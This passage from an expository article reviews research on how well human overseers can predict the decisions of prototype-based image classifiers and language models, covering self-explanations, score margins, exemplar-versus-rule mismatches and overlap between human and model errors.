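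However, the car failed in every unfamiliar scene in the test and succeeded in every ordinary one. A participant could therefore do well by giving a low rating to any scene that looked unlike the prototypes, without understanding how the car chooses between braking and turning. That habit would be useful for an overseer, but it would not identify failures on the ordinary track or unfamiliar scenes that the car could handle. Participants might also have learned it just as well from random pictures of the ordinary track. Adding a third group that saw such pictures would show whether the choice of prototypes mattered.

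### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in words, which might help people more than examples do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer altered yes-or-no questions. Participants made predictions before and after seeing the model's explanation of its answer to the original question.

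Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the baseball study, by contrast, the neighbors improved predictions but slightly lowered confidence. An overseer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may check fewer decisions.

The explanations helped most when they stated a condition that also applied to the altered question. They could mislead people when they included a plausible detail that did not determine the model's answer. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how the model would answer about police officers. Prototype explanations have a similar weakness, since a stored case shows what the input resembled but not which change would alter the decision.

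Other language models benefit much more from such explanations. In the same study, the models Hong and Roth used as predictors improved by about 15 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations improved language models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points and corrected up to about a third of their mistakes. The explanations therefore contain useful information, but these results don't show that people can use it.

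Some of that information is also more about the question than the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that a model's step-by-step reasoning raised a language model's accuracy in predicting the answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the task was to predict Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it was to predict other models' answers, so most of the benefit came from help with the question itself.

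The same check would work for case-based classifiers. Researchers could show people the stored cases of a different classifier trained on the same task. If those cases helped people predict the original classifier just as well, people would be learning about birds or propaganda in general, not about that classifier.

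## When a mismatch makes predictions wrong

An overseer can misjudge a classifier's scores and still predict its label, because the label depends only on which class scores highest. If the overseer judges similarity differently from the classifier, the prediction is wrong only on inputs where that difference changes the highest-scoring class. The number of such inputs depends on the size of the overseer's errors and on the classifier's margin, the gap between its two highest scores.

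### How large an error the margin can absorb

Suppose the overseer estimates every class score, and each estimate is within e of the classifier's actual score. The estimate for the winning class is too low by e at most, and the estimate for any other class is too high by e at most. The winner's estimated lead over another class is therefore at least

(winner's score − e) − (other class's score + e) = actual lead − 2e

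The margin is the winning class's smallest actual lead over any other class. If it exceeds 2e, the winner also leads every other class in the overseer's estimates, so the prediction is right.

In the earlier example, ProtoPNet's totals were 2.84 for class A and 2.94 for class B. The margin is 0.10, so the condition guarantees a correct prediction only if e is below 0.05. An overseer who overestimates A by 0.06 and underestimates B by 0.06 estimates 2.90 and 2.88 and wrongly predicts A. With errors of 0.04, the estimates are 2.88 and 2.90, and the overseer correctly predicts B. An error of 0.05 is very small, equivalent to misjudging the squared distance for A's closest match by about 5%.

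Errors can also add up across matches. If the overseer misjudges each match by up to 0.1, the total for a class with ten learned prototypes can be off by 1, and only margins above 2 are safe. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is about three times the typical error in one match. But an overseer who consistently gives color too much weight will err in the same direction on every match that involves color.

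Predictions can also be right when the condition fails. An overseer who overestimates every class by the same amount still ranks the classes correctly, however large the error. Yan and colleagues prove a version of the condition for their fitted models in which the estimated lead must exceed 2e. This version is more useful to an overseer, who knows the estimated lead but not the classifier's margin. An overseer whose estimates are never off by more than 0.5 can rely on any prediction with an estimated lead above 1.

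In their three tasks, the condition held for 95.5% of inputs when the network chose electricity bids, 91.9% when it predicted incomes and 79.9% when it predicted credit card defaults. These were ordinary networks, and the predictor was a formula rather than a person. The equivalent figures for people and part-prototype networks are unknown, because the human studies of ProtoPNet collected choices and similarity ratings but no estimates of class totals.

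### What the classifier stores

An overseer who is wrong about what a classifier stores will mispredict it on inputs near exceptional cases. In the example of the two kinds of bird with different wing stripes, suppose the classifier works like the exemplar model and adds up a new bird's similarity to all six known birds, while the overseer compares the new bird with the average of each kind. The table covers stripes from 0 to 10 millimeters.

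| Stripe (mm) | Classifier's label | Overseer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.83 | A | A |
| 3.83 to 5.25 | B | **A** |
| 5.25 to 8.34 | B | B |
| 8.34 to 10 | A | **B** |

If new birds are evenly spread over this range, the overseer mispredicts about 31% of them. Yet the overseer's method gives the classifier's label for five of the six known birds. The exception is the A bird with a stripe of 9, which an overseer checking the method on known birds would probably dismiss as an oddity. If the test used only new birds with stripes between 5.5 and 8, the overseer would predict every label correctly, but with stripes between 8.5 and 10, every prediction would be wrong. A prediction score can therefore depend as much on the choice of test inputs as on what the overseer understands.

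A large margin doesn't protect against this kind of mistake. For a stripe of 9, the classifier gives A a probability of 0.79 and B 0.21, a margin of 0.58. The overseer estimates 0.08 for A, which is off by 0.71. To guarantee that the overseer predicts the right category, the margin would have to be more than twice that error, or 1.42, but the margin between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The overseer would also be confident in the wrong prediction, with an estimate of 0.92 for B.

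Remembering more cases doesn't solve the problem either. A small network might store one real stripe per kind, 2 for A and 6.5 for B. It would label every bird with a stripe below 4.25 as A and the rest as B. An overseer who remembered all six birds and judged by the exemplar model would mispredict the network's labels for stripes between 3.83 and 4.25 and above 8.34, or about 21% of new birds. To predict well, the overseer has to know which cases the network kept. This is possible in principle with ProtoPNet, because it can display all its learned prototypes.

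These percentages follow from the formulas. In experiments with nonsense words and cartoon animals, some people answered much as if they compared items with averages. The prediction studies did not report results for exceptional inputs separately, so it is an inference that such people would mispredict a real case-based classifier near its exceptions.

A similar mismatch can go unnoticed in real data. In the bidding task, Yan and colleagues compared a neural network with a model that explicitly weighs past cases. The two chose the same bid for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.112. Someone who thought the network worked like the case-based model would have predicted its bid correctly for nearly all of these inputs, and would have had little reason to suspect a problem before conditions changed.

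### Which features count

When the overseer and the classifier rely on different features, the overseer's predictions go wrong on inputs where those features point to different labels. For example, a photograph may show an object with its usual shape but an unusual texture, color or background. Tests have shown that ProtoPNet is sensitive to this kind of change. Its scores fell when Hoffmann and colleagues removed compression that people could hardly see, and one prototype that shows red webbed feet matched red feet without webbing. These tests measured the network's scores, but nobody asked people to predict its labels for the changed photographs.

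*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares people with ordinary networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with a clock's texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 60% for a large image network trained on pictures with captions. An overseer who expected the network to go by shape would mispredict the other 40% of its answers in this group.

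Blurring the pictures before the network classified them raised its figure to 96% as well. It also made the network's mistakes on distorted pictures more like people's. Error consistency, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. This closed more than half the gap, so much of the mismatch came from fine detail. But the people in this benchmark saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. An overseer who can look longer will see more detail and make fewer mistakes, so blurring may not bring the network as close to that person.

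The weight an overseer gives each feature can also change with the surrounding pictures, as Born and colleagues found. The overseer could therefore predict the classifier's response to a photograph correctly in one setting and wrongly in another.

New combinations of familiar features cause a related problem. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) describe a test with three labeled shapes. A green diamond is a "dax", while a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps". The learner then has to label a green circle. Color alone explains the known labels, so anyone who looks for a simple rule answers "dax". On the exemplar account, the two answers are about equally likely, because the green circle shares its color with the dax and its shape with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically follow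 the rule, although their own experiments tested only machine-learning models.

They compared this with a version in which the learner never sees the purple circle. The green circle then resembles only the dax, so rules and exemplars lead to the same answer. Adding the purple circle should not affect a learner that uses the color rule, but it should make an exemplar-based learner perform worse.

The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues tested got worse when they were trained on additional, correctly labeled examples. One network learned to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" in place of the shape. After training on reviews that never contained "film", it correctly labeled 84% of the test reviews, all of which contained the word and came from one class. When the training data also included reviews with "film" from the other class, accuracy on the same kind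 of test review fell to 30.1%. This was partly because the network learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment. But a similar drop appeared in networks that classified photographs of faces, even after the researchers allowed for how easy each feature was to learn. A network trained to recognize men correctly classified 75.1% of blond men when its training photographs included no blond faces, but only 60.2% when they also included blond women. An overseer would probably expect extra correctly labeled photographs to help, or at least to do no harm.

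Not all networks behave this way. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), transformers that had learned the labels of artificial items during training followed the rule completely. When the labeled examples were in the input instead, transformers gave the two labels about equally often, as the exemplar account predicts. A language model with 70 billion parameters followed rules to some extent even with examples in its input, while one with 1 billion hardly did. Whether an overseer should expect rules or exemplars therefore depends on the type of network, its training, and whether the cases are in its weights or its input.

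Neither study tested a case-based classifier, but the formula for matching networks predicts how one would classify the green circle. Suppose the network's features are color and shape, with equal weight. The green circle has a cosine of 0.5 with the green diamond, 0.5 with the purple circle and 0 with the purple diamond. The sum for "dax" is exp(0.5) = 1.65, and the sum for "fep" is exp(0.5) + exp(0) = 2.65. The network classifies the green circle as "fep" with a probability of 0.62, partly because the purple diamond adds 1 to the sum for "fep" even though it shares neither feature with the green circle. An overseer who had worked out the color rule would predict "dax". A trained matching network might avoid this mismatch by learning features in which color counts for more.

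### How the evidence adds up

An overseer can judge every match correctly and still combine them incorrectly. In the example with totals of 2.84 and 2.94, someone who goes by the closest match wrongly predicts A. This risk arises when one class has the strongest match and another has more matches of moderate strength.

A species with one strong match can lose to a species with many mediocre ones more easily than people might expect. In *This Looks Like That*, the woodpecker's head scored 6.499. A match at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, so ten of them total 6.93. A species with ten such matches would beat the woodpecker if the woodpecker's other nine prototypes matched almost nothing.

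The opposite mistake is to count matches when the classifier uses only the closest one. Someone who counted the three nearest birds as votes would predict B for the bird with a stripe of 8.5, but a classifier that uses one neighbor would label it A. Participants in the baseball study seemed to treat neighbors as votes, and their predictions were less accurate when most of the neighbors' labels differed from the classifier's output.

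Case-based classifiers combine matches by exactly known rules, so it is certain which inputs people might predict wrongly. It is less clear how people combine matches when they have no scores to add up. In Kim and colleagues' study, people picked the species whose matches they rated higher on average, which they could have done by weighing all the matches or by looking for the best one.

### When the overseer's own answer stands in for the classifier's

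People who predict a classifier's label by giving their own answer are wrong whenever the classifier labels the case differently. For experts, these cases are mostly the classifier's mistakes. With the help of examples from PROTOTEX, the case-based propaganda detector, participants predicted 57% of its correct labels and 43% of its errors.

How many errors the strategy can predict depends on how often people and classifiers are wrong about the same inputs. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give a simple way to interpret the usual measure. If a person and a model are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.3 is what would result if the person copied the model's success or failure on 30% of inputs and was independent of it on the rest. The share of the model's errors that the person also gets wrong is then

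κ + (1 − κ)(1 − p)

where κ is the error consistency and p is the accuracy of both. The table assumes that both are right on 90% of inputs.

| Error consistency | Where the figure comes from | Model's errors that the person shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 10% |
| 0.28 | A large image network and people, distorted pictures | 35% |
| 0.43 | Two people, the same pictures | 49% |
| 0.59 | The closest match between a model and people, silhouettes | 63% |

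With two classes, these are also the shares of errors that own-answer guessing predicts. With more classes the shares are lower, because the person and the classifier can give different wrong answers. Even the highest share is little help to an overseer, because a person who predicts an error by making the same error believes the answer is right and has no reason to intervene. Greater overlap in errors therefore raises the prediction score without helping the person notice any failures.

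The figure of 0.59 comes from *More Accurate, Less Human*, in which Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of things such as airplanes, bears and chairs. They compared the models' errors with those of ten people, who were right 72% of the time on average. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of these had lower error consistency with people than two people had with each other on average (0.489). The other four, all commercial models, matched or exceeded that level, so we can no longer safely assume that the gap between human and machine errors will persist.

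Fifteen of the 45 were image networks that Athreya and Malladi turned into simple case-based classifiers. After a fitting stage on other silhouettes, each network gave a silhouette the label of the nearest class prototype in its latent space. One of them, CLIP, was about as accurate as people and shared errors with them almost as much as people did with one another. Another, SigLIP, was more accurate than people but shared far fewer of their errors. Both networks used the same decision rule, so the difference must come from their features and prototypes. The overlap with human errors was measured for these case-based classifiers, but for part-prototype networks its size still has to be inferred.

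Small differences between models mean little in such studies. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 trials, a 95% interval for error consistency can span about 0.2. When they reanalyzed a benchmark of 52 older networks, the gap between people and models held up, but many differences between models did not.

Overlap in errors also changes with image quality. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them. Convolutional networks, the older type on which ProtoPNet was built, shared more errors with people than image-only transformers did on mildly distorted pictures, but fewer on severely distorted ones. With heavy blur or noise, the overlap fell to nearly zero. If part-prototype networks inherit this pattern, an overseer's own answer becomes a worse guide to the network's answer when images are poor. With low contrast, people and models tended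 to fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers, so an overseer who also got the picture wrong would usually still mispredict the model's answer.

People are also no longer always more accurate than models. In *LAION-C*, which uses artificial distortions that models are unlikely to have seen in training, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people. Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs and a person on 90%, with two classes and independent errors. If the person predicts that the model will always give the same answer they would, 140 of 1,000 predictions will be wrong, and in 95 of those cases the model is right and the person is wrong. An overseer who overruled the model after every wrong prediction would be mistaken about two times in three.

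An overseer who guesses that a classifier will give the same answer they would could improve by learning which wrong answers it tends to give. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) found that networks' mistakes concentrate in fewer classes than people's do. With 16 classes, the three most common wrong answers accounted for 63% of the networks' errors, compared with 41% of people's. However, each network's most common wrong answer changed more with the type of distortion than people's did. An overseer who had learned a network's habits on blurred photographs might have to learn them again for noisy ones.
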